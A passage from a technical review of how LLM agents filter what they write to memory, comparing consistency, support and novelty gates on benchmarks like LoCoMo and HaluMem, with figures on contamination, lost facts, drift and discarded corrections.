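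Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, tested a filter that admits a new record only if it agrees with the majority of existing ones. The agent repeatedly read from a store, answered a question about a fictional company and saved its answer. When nine of the first ten records were false, the filter admitted the false answer and rejected the correct one, and the share of false records rose to about 99% with all five models. Without the filter, that share fell to 31% or less in 8 of 15 runs. Checking a new record against the conversation it came from avoids this problem, because errors already in the store do not count as evidence.

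Third, the design makes the loss of true facts more surprising, because the store also held a direct statement of each fact. Zhang and Li attribute the 58% recall on LoCoMo-Contam to facts that the conversation states only indirectly or spreads over many turns, but perhaps the search did not always find the direct statement among the many entries from these long conversations. In one example, the gate gave a score of 0 to the true statement that Calvin went to a car show with his dad, because the entry it used was a long sentence mainly about something else.

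It is also unclear which threshold applied. The main results list 0.7, but example decisions from the same model and benchmark list 0.80. The rising threshold reaches 0.80 only when the store is full. Both thresholds give the same decisions in those examples, because every average is 0 or 1.

### Contamination over time

Zhang and Li describe a "contamination cascade", in which early errors affect more and more of what the agent does. They tracked the store over 100 turns of MemContam and found that, without a gate, contamination stayed at 50%, because half of all new entries were false. At that rate, only the number of false entries grows, to 50 after 100 candidates and 500 after 1,000.

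With the gate, contamination fell below 3% by turn 90, and the F1 of the agent's answers rose to 0.88, compared with about 0.45 without the gate. Part of that rise comes from the growing number of true facts in the store, since an agent cannot answer a question before it has stored the relevant fact. The experiment does not show errors producing new errors, because the false statements came from a fixed list regardless of what the agent had stored.

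### What the gate costs when errors are rare

In practice, false candidates may be much rarer than one in two. Suppose a memory writer proposes 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are false, and the gate performs as Qwen did on LoCoMo-Contam. It rejects 35 of the false candidates (70%) and lets in the other 15. It also rejects 399 of the 950 true ones (42%), so the agent loses those facts.

Contamination falls from 5% to 2.7% (15 of 566 entries). The gate discards about 11 true facts for every false entry it keeps out. The table applies two other sets of pass rates to the same 1,000 candidates.

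| Pass rates from | False entries kept out, of 50 | True facts lost, of 950 | True facts lost per false entry kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B on LoCoMo-Contam | 35 | 399 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B on LoCoMo-Contam | 42 | 304 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B on MSC-Contam | 23 | 70 | 3 |

A gate like this is more useful when the memory writer makes more mistakes. If 400 of the 1,000 candidates were false, roughly the error rate of the better systems on the HaluMem benchmark, the first gate in the table would keep out 280 false entries and lose 252 true ones. This kind of gate also suits tasks where a false entry is much worse than a missing one, such as recording allergies.

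ConsistencyGate may discard fewer true facts in ordinary conversation than these rates imply. On the original LoCoMo conversations, without planted errors, Qwen's answers had an F1 of 0.267 with the gate and 0.271 without it. A gate that discarded 40% of facts at random reduced the score to 0.227. If ConsistencyGate had discarded 42% of the facts that the questions needed, Qwen's score should have fallen about as far. Scout's score fell more, from 0.239 to 0.202.

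### Repairing candidates instead of rejecting them

If the memory writer produces the candidate "Alice graduated from Leeds in 2015" and the conversation supports everything except the year, rejecting the whole entry loses the university too. *Beyond Static Summarization* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes ProMem, a system that tries to keep the part the conversation supports.

ProMem uses *natural language inference*, the task of deciding how one text bears on another. A small model trained for it gives one of three verdicts: the first text entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The check has five steps:

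1. Find the turn of the conversation that is most relevant to the entry.
2. Test whether that turn entails the entry, and keep the entry if it does.
3. Otherwise, have a language model split the entry into atomic facts, each with a single piece of information. "Sarah has a meeting on Sep. 25 at the Oracle office" becomes three facts, about the meeting, the date and the place.
4. Test each atomic fact against the same turn, and keep those that the turn entails.
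5. Give each remaining fact to a language model together with the turn. The model either corrects the fact to match the turn or discards it.

The system then recombines the surviving facts. In the example about Alice, it would keep Leeds and change 2015 to 2012. ConsistencyGate can only admit or reject the entry as it stands.

Yang and colleagues tested ProMem on HaluMem, where the errors come from the memory writer rather than being planted. GPT-4o mini wrote the first draft of the memory. The table compares the full system with a version without the check.

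| | With the check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Entries correct | 94.68% | 93.43% |
| Listed facts stored | 81.37% | 80.84% |
| Questions answered correctly | 63.43% | 60.35% |
| Questions answered wrongly | 17.43% | 21.40% |
| Questions left unanswered | 19.14% | 18.25% |

The check did not reduce the share of listed facts that reached the store, whereas ConsistencyGate lost facts on LoCoMo-Contam. But the check removed only about a fifth of the errors, lowering the share of wrong entries from 6.57% to 5.32%. These figures come without a margin of error, so some of the difference could be chance.

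The check flagged 108 of 1,284 entries (8.4%), but accuracy improved by only 1.25 percentage points. Many of the flagged entries may have been correct already, or the repairs may have failed. The results do not show how many flags were right, or how many facts the model corrected and how many it discarded. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the memory, the check flagged 15.8% of entries. In a test where that model also answered the questions, ProMem's entries were no more accurate than Mem0's (82.3% and 82.6%).

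These accuracy figures are not comparable with HaluMem's own, which cover everything a system extracted. Yang and colleagues give Mem0 an accuracy of 86%, whereas HaluMem gives it 61%, although both report that it stored 43% of the listed facts. The 86% figure probably leaves out many of the extra entries Mem0 wrote, which may be the ones that most need checking.

Testing an entry against a single turn can also discard correct details. Yang and colleagues themselves give the example of a user who refers to extreme sports as "these activities". The conversation supports an entry that names the sports, but that turn alone does not. *Gated Memory* (2026) describes a gate designed for such cases, which takes new facts only from the current exchange but can use earlier turns to work out what the user's words refer to.

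Splitting an entry can hide errors as well. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" might become one fact about the move and another about the job. If a turn mentions both, each fact passes, even if the user never gave the job as the reason for the move. ProMem has a separate step for relations between events, but it is mainly meant to add missing links. The correction step can also introduce errors, because a language model writes the new wording and the procedure does not check it again.

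ProMem averages 4.26 language-model calls and 21 seconds per session, including the steps that recover missing facts. It uses about 11,600 tokens, compared with 10,000 for Mem0. The work can run in the background after a session, so the user does not have to wait for it.

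## What checks on real memory writes let through and throw away

Zhang and Li tested ConsistencyGate mainly on errors they had planted. For their audit, DERIVAUDIT, Liu and Zhao instead collected 400 entries that two memory-writing systems had produced in the ordinary way, half from LoCoMo conversations and half from HaluMem. They ran these entries through several support checks.

The conversation supported 313 of the 391 entries that could be judged and did not support the other 78. A store that admitted all 391 would therefore have a contamination rate of 19.9%.

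### How the entries got their labels

Liu and Zhao first split each entry into all the things that would have to hold for it to be right: its facts, the connections between them, and qualifications such as dates. Two separate instances of a language model then answered three questions about each part:

- Is the part definite enough to check?
- Do the passages from the conversation establish it?
- Do the passages rule it out?

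A fixed rule turned the answers into a label, such as "insufficient evidence" when the passages neither established a part nor ruled it out. An entry counted as supported only if all its parts were. Where the two instances disagreed, a third judge answered the same questions without knowing where the earlier answers came from. Only passages from before the entry was written counted as evidence, so a later change in the user's life could not make an entry wrong.

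Asking a model the three questions gave more stable results than asking it to pick a label. When the researchers reworded the instructions, the answers to the questions scored 0.81 to 0.91 for stability, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for directly chosen labels. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample, which is better evidence of accuracy because two instances of a model can make the same mistakes.

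### Evidence outside the cited passages

Suppose Alice says, "They give everyone Fridays off", and the memory writer stores "Alice's employer, Corvida, gives everyone Fridays off". The writer cites only that remark, but Alice named her employer three sessions earlier. A gate that reads only the cited passage should reject the entry, although the conversation supports it.

The cited passages were insufficient for 42.5% of the LoCoMo entries and 51% of the HaluMem ones. Liu and Zhao then added up to 12 earlier passages, found with BM25, a search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. With the added passages, 60% of the insufficiently cited entries across both collections were supported. This raised the share of supported entries from 53.5% to 79.5% on LoCoMo and from 47% to 77% on HaluMem.

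Even with the right passages, a gate can reject a supported entry if it checks them one at a time. Neither of Alice's two remarks supports the entry about Corvida on its own, so a gate that scores each remark separately and keeps the highest score will reject it. Of the 201 entries that their own citations supported, 39 needed several passages together. ProMem's single-turn check would have trouble with these.

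### True pieces joined into an unsupported claim

Checking a memory against more of the conversation history can also expose an error. In one LoCoMo conversation, Tim says that he is learning the violin and, separately, that he has played the piano for about four months. The memory writer recorded that he had been learning the violin for about four months. The cited passages seemed to support this memory, but the wider history didn't support it.

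Each piece of that entry appears somewhere in the conversation, and only the combination is wrong. The unsupported entries include several variations on this:

- **A plan becomes an activity.** Sharon Brown hopes to establish a sports academy, and her friends are generally supportive. According to the entry, she is already building the academy and they support her in it.
- **A feeling gets a new cause.** Sam is learning to draw and is frustrated with a new phone. In the entry, he is frustrated with his progress in drawing.
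- **An old arrangement becomes a new one.** Calvin has a deal to continue working with the singer Frank Ocean. The entry describes the collaboration as new, which the conversation contradicts.

*AgentMemGate* (Sharma, Fowlersmith and Maamari, 2026) found that Mem0 presented 35% of users' unresolved plans as current facts, and Graphiti 27%. The paper proposes holding plans aside until the user confirms them.

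### What the gates admitted

Liu and Zhao tested three gates, each with Qwen3-30B, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B. In the first gate, the model reads the cited passages and judges the entry as a whole. In the second, it does the same with the wider history. The third also lists the entry's parts and asks the model to consider all of them before giving one verdict. The table shows the published rates as counts.

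| Model and gate | Unsupported entries admitted, of 78 | Supported entries lost, of 313 | Contamination | Supported entries lost per unsupported one kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 78 | 0 | 19.9% | – |
| Qwen, cited passages | 66 | 30 | 18.9% | 2.5 |
| Qwen, wider history | 63 | 31 | 18.3% | 2.1 |
| Qwen, wider history and parts | 60 | 29 | 17.4% | 1.6 |
| Gemma, cited passages | 52 | 51 | 16.6% | 2.0 |
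| Gemma, wider history | 60 | 9 | 16.5% | 0.5 |
| Gemma, wider history and parts | 46 | 19 | 13.5% | 0.6 |
| Llama, cited passages | 65 | 17 | 18.0% | 1.3 |
| Llama, wider history | 70 | 8 | 18.7% | 1.0 |
| Llama, wider history and parts | 69 | 8 | 18.4% | 0.9 |

The checks let through 59% to 90% of the unsupported entries. With Qwen, even the most detailed check lowered contamination only from 19.9% to 17.4%. That check let through six fewer unsupported entries than the check on cited passages, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

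Wider history helped the gates keep good entries. Of the 112 entries that the wider history had rescued, Gemma admitted 58% when it saw only the citations and 95.5% when it saw the wider history. Qwen improved from 82% to 94%, and Llama from 86% to 98%. But Gemma and Llama also admitted more unsupported entries when they saw the wider history.

Mistaken labels cannot explain most of the failures. If 4% of the 391 labels are wrong, about 16 entries are affected. Even if all 16 were supported entries mislabeled as unsupported, and Qwen's most detailed check had admitted every one, it would still have let through 44 of the remaining 62 unsupported entries, or 71%.

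Qwen's threshold matters more. Without a tuned threshold, Qwen admitted 96 to 99% of the unsupported entries. Liu and Zhao chose the threshold to keep the false-positive rate at or below 10%, which apparently means rejecting no more than a tenth of the supported entries. A stricter threshold would have stopped more errors but also rejected more good entries.

### Why real errors are harder to catch than planted ones

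With its most detailed check, the Qwen model in DERIVAUDIT kept 91% of the good entries but admitted 77% of the unsupported ones. The fairest comparison is with ConsistencyGate's results on MSC-Contam, where a slightly larger Qwen model kept 93% of the true statements and admitted 54% of the planted errors.

The same gap appears within Liu and Zhao's own work. They also built 512 artificial test records, some with connections that the evidence did not support. The table shows how often each model rejected unsupported entries when judging each entry as a whole.

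| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial records | 61% | 94% | 60% |
| Real entries, with wider history | 19% | 23% | 10% |

One reason is that planted errors usually conflict with the source, such as "Germany" where the conversation has "Sweden", while real unsupported entries seldom do. Of 631 parts of real entries, only four had a final label of contradicted. For example, nothing in the history contradicts the claim that Sharon Brown is building an academy, so the checker has to detect that nothing supports it.

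True remarks can also mislead the checker. Liu and Zhao gave Qwen 69 false entries, each with the true remarks that made it plausible, and Qwen accepted 88%. When they replaced those remarks with unrelated text of the same length from the conversation, it accepted 10%. Listing each entry's parts reduced that 10% to zero, but Qwen still accepted 88% when the true remarks were present.

Qwen usually changed its verdict when the researchers removed all the passages that supported a true entry, and it almost always rejected the entry when they added an explicit correction. This shows that it did not simply overlook distant evidence.

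Other kinds of checker show a similar weakness. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) examined detectors that compare embeddings. The detectors perfectly separated faithful answers from wrong ones swapped in from other questions, but when the wrong answers contained subtler errors by ChatGPT, they also flagged every faithful answer. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of many such benchmarks, warns that artificial errors reflect the procedure that created them, so success on them may not carry over to real errors.

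### Splitting entries and adding checks

Splitting an entry into separate claims can hide errors in the connections between them, as in the example of the move to Boston. On the artificial records, Liu and Zhao found that checking claims one by one caught 16.5% of the unsupported connections with Qwen and none with Gemma or Llama.

Adding the connections to the list of things to check did not solve the problem for every model. Gemma caught 99% of the unsupported connections but kept only 77% of the valid entries that needed several passages, compared with 92% when it judged entries as a whole. Qwen caught 29% of the unsupported connections, compared with 61% when it was asked a single question, and used more than twice as many tokens. Prompt wording often mattered more than the choice of method.

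Long lists of checks can also make a gate reject good entries. If a model passes each true part of an entry 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, an entry with five true parts passes in full only 77% of the time ($0.95^5$).

In a test, Liu and Zhao added true details to the list of things to check and left the entry itself unchanged. With four extra details, the share of valid entries that Gemma admitted fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, and Llama's share fell from 97.4% to 35.5%. Qwen's fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%, although its support score dropped for nearly every entry.

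Gemma may have made fewer mistakes than its result suggests. The extra details came from other entries about the same conversation, but the evidence shown to the model stayed the same. The prompt asked whether that evidence supported every listed part, so "no" was the correct answer if it did not cover the new details. Repeating the test with evidence for each detail would show how much of the drop was due to mistakes.

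### How entries drift as the system rewrites them

An entry can still change after it passes a check, because many systems merge and rewrite entries to save space, and each rewrite can drop a qualification. "Alice may visit Leeds in May" could become "Alice is visiting Leeds in May" and then "Alice visited Leeds".

Liu and Zhao measured two kinds of drift over repeated rounds of rewriting, in the recorded time of an event and in whether it was recorded as planned, uncertain or real.

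| Writer | Timing changed, first extraction | Timing changed, round 4 | Certainty changed, first extraction | Certainty changed, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8.4% | 69.7% | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen | 7.0% | 91.1% | 12.0% | 92.6% |

The set of entries and the writer's settings also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase.

Drift also varies greatly with the material. A-MEM revises its descriptions of old notes when related ones arrive, and *BioMem* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tracked those revisions across six biomedical tasks. In a task on predicting opioid overdoses, a language-model judge found unsupported content in about 10% of the notes that A-MEM had never rewritten and 80% of those it had rewritten at least five times. In two tasks based on hospital records, the share stayed below 2%. Some notes went back and forth between supported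 and unsupported, so a rewrite can occasionally remove an error.

How often an agent rewrites its memory also matters. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied agents that turn solved problems into general lessons. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in one set. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions, revising them after each puzzle, and after ten rounds it solved 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

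This decline also occurred in stronger models. On a larger set of puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. With full control of its own memory, it peaked at 80% but was down to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, but stayed above the 40% it scored without memory.

One remedy is to treat every rewrite as a new candidate. *MEMOIR* (2026) replaces a group of entries with a merged one only if the merged entry passes three tests:

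- At least 60% of a panel of model judges find that it has lost nothing.
- At least 45% of the meaningful words in the originals survive.
- It is at most 90% as long as the originals combined.

The second test could easily miss a lost qualification, because lists of common words to ignore often include "may" and "might". The judges therefore have to catch such changes.

The judges also compare the merged entry with the entries it replaces, so they cannot catch an error that was already in those entries. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes periodically comparing entries with an unchangeable record of the original observations, which would prevent small changes from adding up unnoticed.

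### Setting the threshold from the costs

A gate has to balance storing errors against losing facts. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general rule for such decisions, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a candidate entry is supported, $c_{\text{false}}$ the cost of storing an unsupported entry, and $c_{\text{lost}}$ the cost of losing a supported one, with correct decisions costing nothing.

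Admitting the candidate is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_{\text{false}}$. Rejecting it is a mistake with probability $p$, so its expected cost is $p\,c_{\text{lost}}$. Admitting is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{false}}<p\,c_{\text{lost}}$$

which rearranges to

$$p>\frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}}+c_{\text{lost}}}$$

If storing a false entry is as harmful as losing a true one, the threshold is 0.5. If it is four times as harmful, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. ConsistencyGate's threshold of 0.7 would be right if its scores were accurate probabilities and storing a false entry did 7/3, or about 2.3, times as much harm as losing a true one.

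Liu and Zhao's tests of later answers give a first estimate of the harm done by a distorted entry and by a missing one. They gave a model a correct entry, a distorted one or none, and kept the rest of the context the same. Replacing the correct entry with the distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model, on questions whose answers the distortion changed. Leaving the entry out raised it by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that only that entry could answer. Putting each model's two figures into the formula gives thresholds between 0.47 and 0.49.

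These increases are so large because the researchers chose questions that depended on the entry. The results show that either mistake can ruin an answer, but not how often this happens in practice. The test also counts "I don't know" and a confident wrong answer as equal failures.

The last column of the table of gates shows when each gate is worth using. Qwen's most detailed check loses 1.6 supported entries for each unsupported one it keeps out, so it beats storing everything only if storing an unsupported entry does more than 1.6 times as much harm as losing a supported one. If the two do equal harm, Gemma with the wider history is clearly better than storing everything, Llama with the wider history is about the same, and Qwen is worse.

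The formula also needs accurate probabilities, but checkers often give inaccurate ones. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) found that when one checker gave claims a 5% chance of being supported, 29% of them were. If losing a fact were three times as bad as storing a false one, the threshold would be 0.25, and a gate using these scores would reject those claims even though their actual rate of support is above the threshold.

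Probabilities read from a model's next word, as in ConsistencyGate's faster version, may be especially unreliable. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a model had to pick the better of two answers. Its next-word probabilities were off by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.12 for the probabilities it stated when asked. In DERIVAUDIT, Gemma's next-word probabilities were very close to 0 or 1. In 120 judgements that Liu and Zhao examined closely, the rejected answer had a median probability of about one in ten billion, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would change almost nothing.

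A developer can label a sample of real entries, count the bad entries accepted and the good entries rejected at each threshold, and choose the threshold whose mistakes do the least total harm. This avoids relying on the scores as probabilities.

### When the two costs differ

Losing a fact does little harm if the agent can ask for it again. A travel agent with no record of Alice's seat preference can ask her in one sentence, but one that has stored the wrong preference may put her in the wrong seat without asking. This favours a high threshold for storing facts, but only if the agent does ask when a fact is missing.

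Many agents seldom ask clarifying questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate computers for users who leave some requirements unsaid. On the information tasks where most of these omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 did so 12% of the time, and no other model did so more than 5% of the time. Over half of all the questions were about something the user had already stated. An agent also has no reason to ask about a nut allergy if nothing in its memory suggests one.

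Whether a model answers safely when its memory is missing information depends on the model and on whether it can decline to answer. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) compared an empty memory with one that kept a wrong conclusion but not the working behind it. Four of eight models confidently repeated the wrong conclusion but declined to answer when the memory was empty. The OpenAI and Anthropic models declined in both cases. When they had to fill in a form that didn't let them decline, however, they entered the wrong value 72 to 100% of the time, and never did so with an empty memory.

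Wrong entries do even more harm when they lead to dangerous actions. In *When Memory Lies* (2026), GPT-4o had to navigate around deadly holes. With an outdated memory of where things were, it reached its goal in 14% of runs and died in 74%. With no memory, it reached its goal in 29% and died in 28%.

Other tasks depend on memory. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) found that switching memory off removed all misleading answers, but the agent then used the user's preferences only 2% of the time. A strict gate can do similar damage on a smaller scale. *SLICE-Mem* (2026) tried nine thresholds for a gate that scores how important a message is, and the lenient threshold of 0.2 gave the best answers overall. At 0.9, the score on reasoning questions fell from 47 to 33. The 0.2 threshold does not transfer to a check that scores how well a memory is supported, because this gate scores only importance.

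The harm from a wrong entry can even differ between two uses of that entry. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stored delivery address. An agent can reasonably send routine documents there without checking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. A write-time gate has to use one threshold for both deliveries, because it runs before the user has ordered either.

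## Novelty checks and the problem of corrections

A candidate may not be worth storing even if the conversation fully supports it, because the store may already hold it. A novelty check compares each candidate with the existing entries and rejects candidates that add too little.

Khan and Lipizzi (2026) show in *Memory in the Loop* how duplicates harm retrieval. Four OpenAI models, from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.5, helped a user plan a trip. The user stated five requirements early and asked the models to list them at the end. The models could see only the last four messages, so they had to save the requirements with a memory tool. Because they couldn't see what they had already saved, they stored up to four copies of the same requirement. Copies took up two to five of the eight entries that retrieval returned. On average, the models recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 of the five requirements.

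Khan and Lipizzi then added a check that skipped a save if the new entry's similarity to the closest stored entry was at least 0.70. It blocked 109 duplicates, rejected no new facts and raised average recall to between 4.8 and 5. The threshold was easy to choose, because entries about different requirements never had a similarity above 0.496. Some duplicates still got through, including "Traveler is vegetarian" alongside "User is vegetarian". No requirement changed during the conversation, so there were no corrections that the check could have blocked by mistake.

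A novelty check can also save model calls, and comparing embeddings takes very little compute. Mem0 uses a language model to decide what to do with every batch of candidates, even when they are plainly new or repeated.

The usual measure of novelty, used in A-MAC, is 1 minus the candidate's highest similarity to any stored entry. For example, the candidate "Alice finished her degree in 2012" might have a similarity of 0.90 to an entry about her graduation, 0.30 to one about her job and 0.05 to one about her nut allergy. Its novelty is then 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. A candidate about her new dog, with a highest similarity of 0.25, has a novelty of 0.75. The simplest gates apply a cut-off to this number. The system in *ElephantBroker* (2026), for instance, does not store a candidate if its similarity to the closest entry exceeds a set threshold.

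### How SAGE sorts candidates

Wang, Brahma and Henao (2026), in *SAGE*, use novelty to decide which candidates need a language model at all. Their gate compares the candidate $c$ with all $N$ stored entries $m_i$, and computes a support score $s$ that gives the closest entries the most weight:

$$s=\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\kappa\cos(c,m_i)}\right)\qquad \nu=\frac{1-s}{2}$$

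"Support" here means similarity to the store, not evidence in the conversation. The novelty score $\nu$ runs from 0 to 1. The number $\kappa$ sets how strongly the closest entries dominate, and SAGE estimates it from how closely the stored embeddings point in the same direction.

The sum makes novelty depend on how many stored entries are similar to the new one. With $\kappa=10$ and similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the novelty is 0.105. If the second similarity is also 0.9, novelty falls to 0.070. In realistic stores the effect may be small, since $s$ is never more than $(\ln N)/\kappa$ below the highest similarity. For embeddings of 384 numbers whose average has a length of 0.5, SAGE's method gives a $\kappa$ of about 256, so in a store of 1,000 entries $s$ would be within 0.03 of the highest similarity.

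SAGE compares $\nu$ with a threshold $\tau$ and takes one of three routes:

- **Add** the candidate without a model call if $\nu$ is at least $\tau+0.025$.
- **Merge** it if $\nu$ is at least $\tau$ but below $\tau+0.025$. A language model combines the candidate with an existing entry.
- **Drop** it without a model call if $\nu$ is below $\tau$.

As a store fills up, even new facts tend to land near old ones, so a fixed threshold would reject more and more of them. SAGE therefore lowers the threshold as the density $\rho$ rises, where $\rho$ is the number of entries divided by a measure of how widely they spread:

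$$\tau=0.025+0.25\,e^{-2\rho}$$

It also smooths the threshold so that one busy turn cannot shift it abruptly. Leaving the smoothing aside, the rule works out as follows.

| Density $\rho$ | Threshold $\tau$ | Adds if $s$ is | Merges if $s$ is | Drops if $s$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.275 | up to 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.45 | above 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.117 | up to 0.72 | 0.72 to 0.77 | above 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.059 | up to 0.83 | 0.83 to 0.88 | above 0.88 |
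| Very high | 0.025 | up to 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.95 | above 0.95 |

### What SAGE saves and what it costs

Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with Mem0 on LoCoMo. With GPT-4o mini, writing to memory became 3.4 times cheaper and 2.5 times faster.

| | Mem0 | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls while writing | 3,217 | 2,297 |
| Tokens while writing | 5.55 million | 2.16 million |
| Cost of writing | $1.24 | $0.36 |
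| Time spent writing | 39.3 minutes | 15.7 minutes |
| Total time, including search | 106.3 minutes | 81.5 minutes |

Both systems needed the same 1,696 calls to extract candidates, but SAGE used the model less in the decisions that followed, sending it only 10.3% of candidates for merging. Across all eight models tested, this share ranged from 2.7% to 10.6%.

The answers were about equally good. A language-model judge gave SAGE an average score of 52.2% and Mem0 53.5%, but this average gives four kinds of question equal weight, and one kind has only 96 questions. Across all 1,540 questions, the results correspond to 898 correct answers for SAGE and 896 for Mem0.

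SAGE had a higher average F1 than Mem0 with all seven smaller open models, by 0.03 to 2.4 points. The scores that the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, gave these models are hard to believe. It passed 85% of the answers from a Llama model with one billion parameters, a far higher share than it passed from GPT-4o mini. Wang and colleagues also tuned the threshold on a fifth of LoCoMo, so part of the test data influenced the settings.

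Their comparison with fixed thresholds shows how much a novelty check can lower F1. With Qwen2.5-3B, F1 was 32.4 at a fixed threshold of 0.10, slightly better than 31.2 with the adaptive threshold. It fell to 27.4 at 0.15, 18.2 at 0.20 and 4.8 at 0.30. Qwen2.5-1.5B was much less sensitive to the threshold and did best with the adaptive one.

When added to A-MEM, SAGE has no merge route. It drops every candidate with a support score above 0.572 and passes the rest to A-MEM unchanged. This avoided 16 to 18% of A-MEM's model calls. The judge's scores changed by at most 0.65 points with four open models but fell by 2 points with GPT-4o mini. Wang and colleagues say they took the 0.572 threshold from an artificial diary, without using LoCoMo, but they chose the diary's settings so that its scores would match LoCoMo's.

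### Why corrections look redundant

A correction usually repeats most of the statement it corrects. If memory holds "The service runs on port 8000", the correction "The service runs on port 8080" differs by one digit, so a novelty check may discard it as a duplicate and keep the obsolete port.

Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, measured how similar a new statement is to an old one in 98 labelled pairs.

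| Relation of the new statement to the old one | Pairs | Average similarity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats it | 32 | 0.80 | 0.49 to 1.00 |
| Contradicts it | 22 | 0.81 | 0.53 to 1.00 |
| Should be merged with it | 22 | 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.99 |
| Is new | 22 | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.61 |

In this set, a similarity threshold just above 0.61 would admit every new fact, but it could not separate repeats from contradictions, whose scores cover almost the same range. No threshold identified repeats with a precision above 0.67. The statements to be merged were the most similar of all, so a gate that drops near-duplicates would lose them first. The set is small, and Yadav develops MemStrata, a memory product built to solve this problem, but the overlap is to be expected when changing a single word reverses the meaning.

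Wang and colleagues intend SAGE's merge route for candidates that refine, correct or supersede an entry, but the rule uses only the support score and does not test for any of these. For example, a correction might have a support score of 0.81, close to Yadav's average for contradictions. SAGE would drop it at a density of 0.5, and at a density of 1 would add it as a separate entry and leave the old one in place. The model can merge the two only if the density is between about 0.64 and 0.86. Similarities vary between embedding models, so these figures are only a guide, but the merge band is narrow at any density. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE may drop distinct facts with similar embeddings.

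In A-MAC, novelty is one of five signals, so a low score does not settle the matter by itself. It can still tip the balance. Suppose the store holds "Alice is working from the Leeds office this week", and Alice then says that she is in York instead. The following ratings are illustrative, with equal weights of 0.2 and A-MAC's threshold of 0.55. The correction gets 0.5 for usefulness, 0.8 for confidence, 1.0 for recency and 0.2 for type, because her location is temporary. Its novelty is 0.1:

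$$S=0.2\times(0.5+0.8+0.1+1.0+0.2)=0.52$$

A-MAC rejects the correction, and the agent keeps using Leeds as Alice's location. If the store had held nothing about her location, the same statement would have had a novelty of 1.0, scored 0.70 and been stored. With these ratings, A-MAC rejects any correction whose similarity to the old entry is above 0.75.

Zhang and colleagues included a rule for conflicts, but it runs only after a candidate has passed the threshold, so it does not apply to this one. They define a conflict as different content with a similarity above 0.85, so every correction the rule is meant to catch has a novelty below 0.15.

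In A-MAC's published procedure, a correction that passes replaces the old entry only if it has the higher score. If the system compares it with the score the old entry received on arrival, the old entry has an advantage, because the store held nothing like it at the time. With equal weights, a novelty of 1.0 instead of 0.1 adds 0.18 to the score. If the correction does not score higher, the procedure keeps both entries, and the agent has to choose between them later.

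### How many corrections get lost

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues come closest to measuring this problem in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). They tested their own commercial service, MemClaw, with 200 pairs of contradictory statements, such as two different claims about where a service runs. MemClaw checks for near-duplicates before it stores a statement and looks for contradictions only afterwards.

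The duplicate check rejected 206 of the 400 statements. In the 90 pairs where both statements passed the check, MemClaw marked the older one as outdated every time. Overall, it detected a contradiction in only 98 of the 200 pairs.

Only about half of the 206 rejections could be lost corrections, because the rest fell on the first statement of a pair, which was not the correction. Many of the rejected statements were exact duplicates, partly because the test generated repetitive text. Margalit and colleagues say they cannot separate this repetition from the real effect.

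Benchmarks of changing facts do not isolate the effect either. Chen and colleagues found that Mem0 missed 74% of the updates in the Medium version of HaluMem, but they did not record how many of these misses a duplicate check caused. LoCoMo scores would be little help, because an agent can lose many corrections and still lose few points if few questions depend on those corrections. A direct test would send naturally worded corrections through the same system with the novelty check on and off, and count how many reach the store in each case.

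### Comparing values and testing for contradiction

When a new statement closely resembles a stored one, the system can overwrite the old entry instead of dropping the new one. This saves the correction, but it relies on similarity to decide whether two statements concern the same fact. *StaleBench* tested such a rule on facts that change over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. When every statement gave the full name, the current fact came first in retrieval for 86% of questions. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", this fell to 51%. A rule that always recognized which statements concerned the same fact would have reached 98% with full names and 83% with short forms.

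To tell corrections from repeats, Yadav's MemStrata compares values directly and does not use similarity. It breaks a statement into a subject, a relation and an object, such as *service*, *runs on port* and *8080*. If an entry has the same subject and relation but a different object, the new statement replaces it. If the object is also the same, the statement is a repeat.

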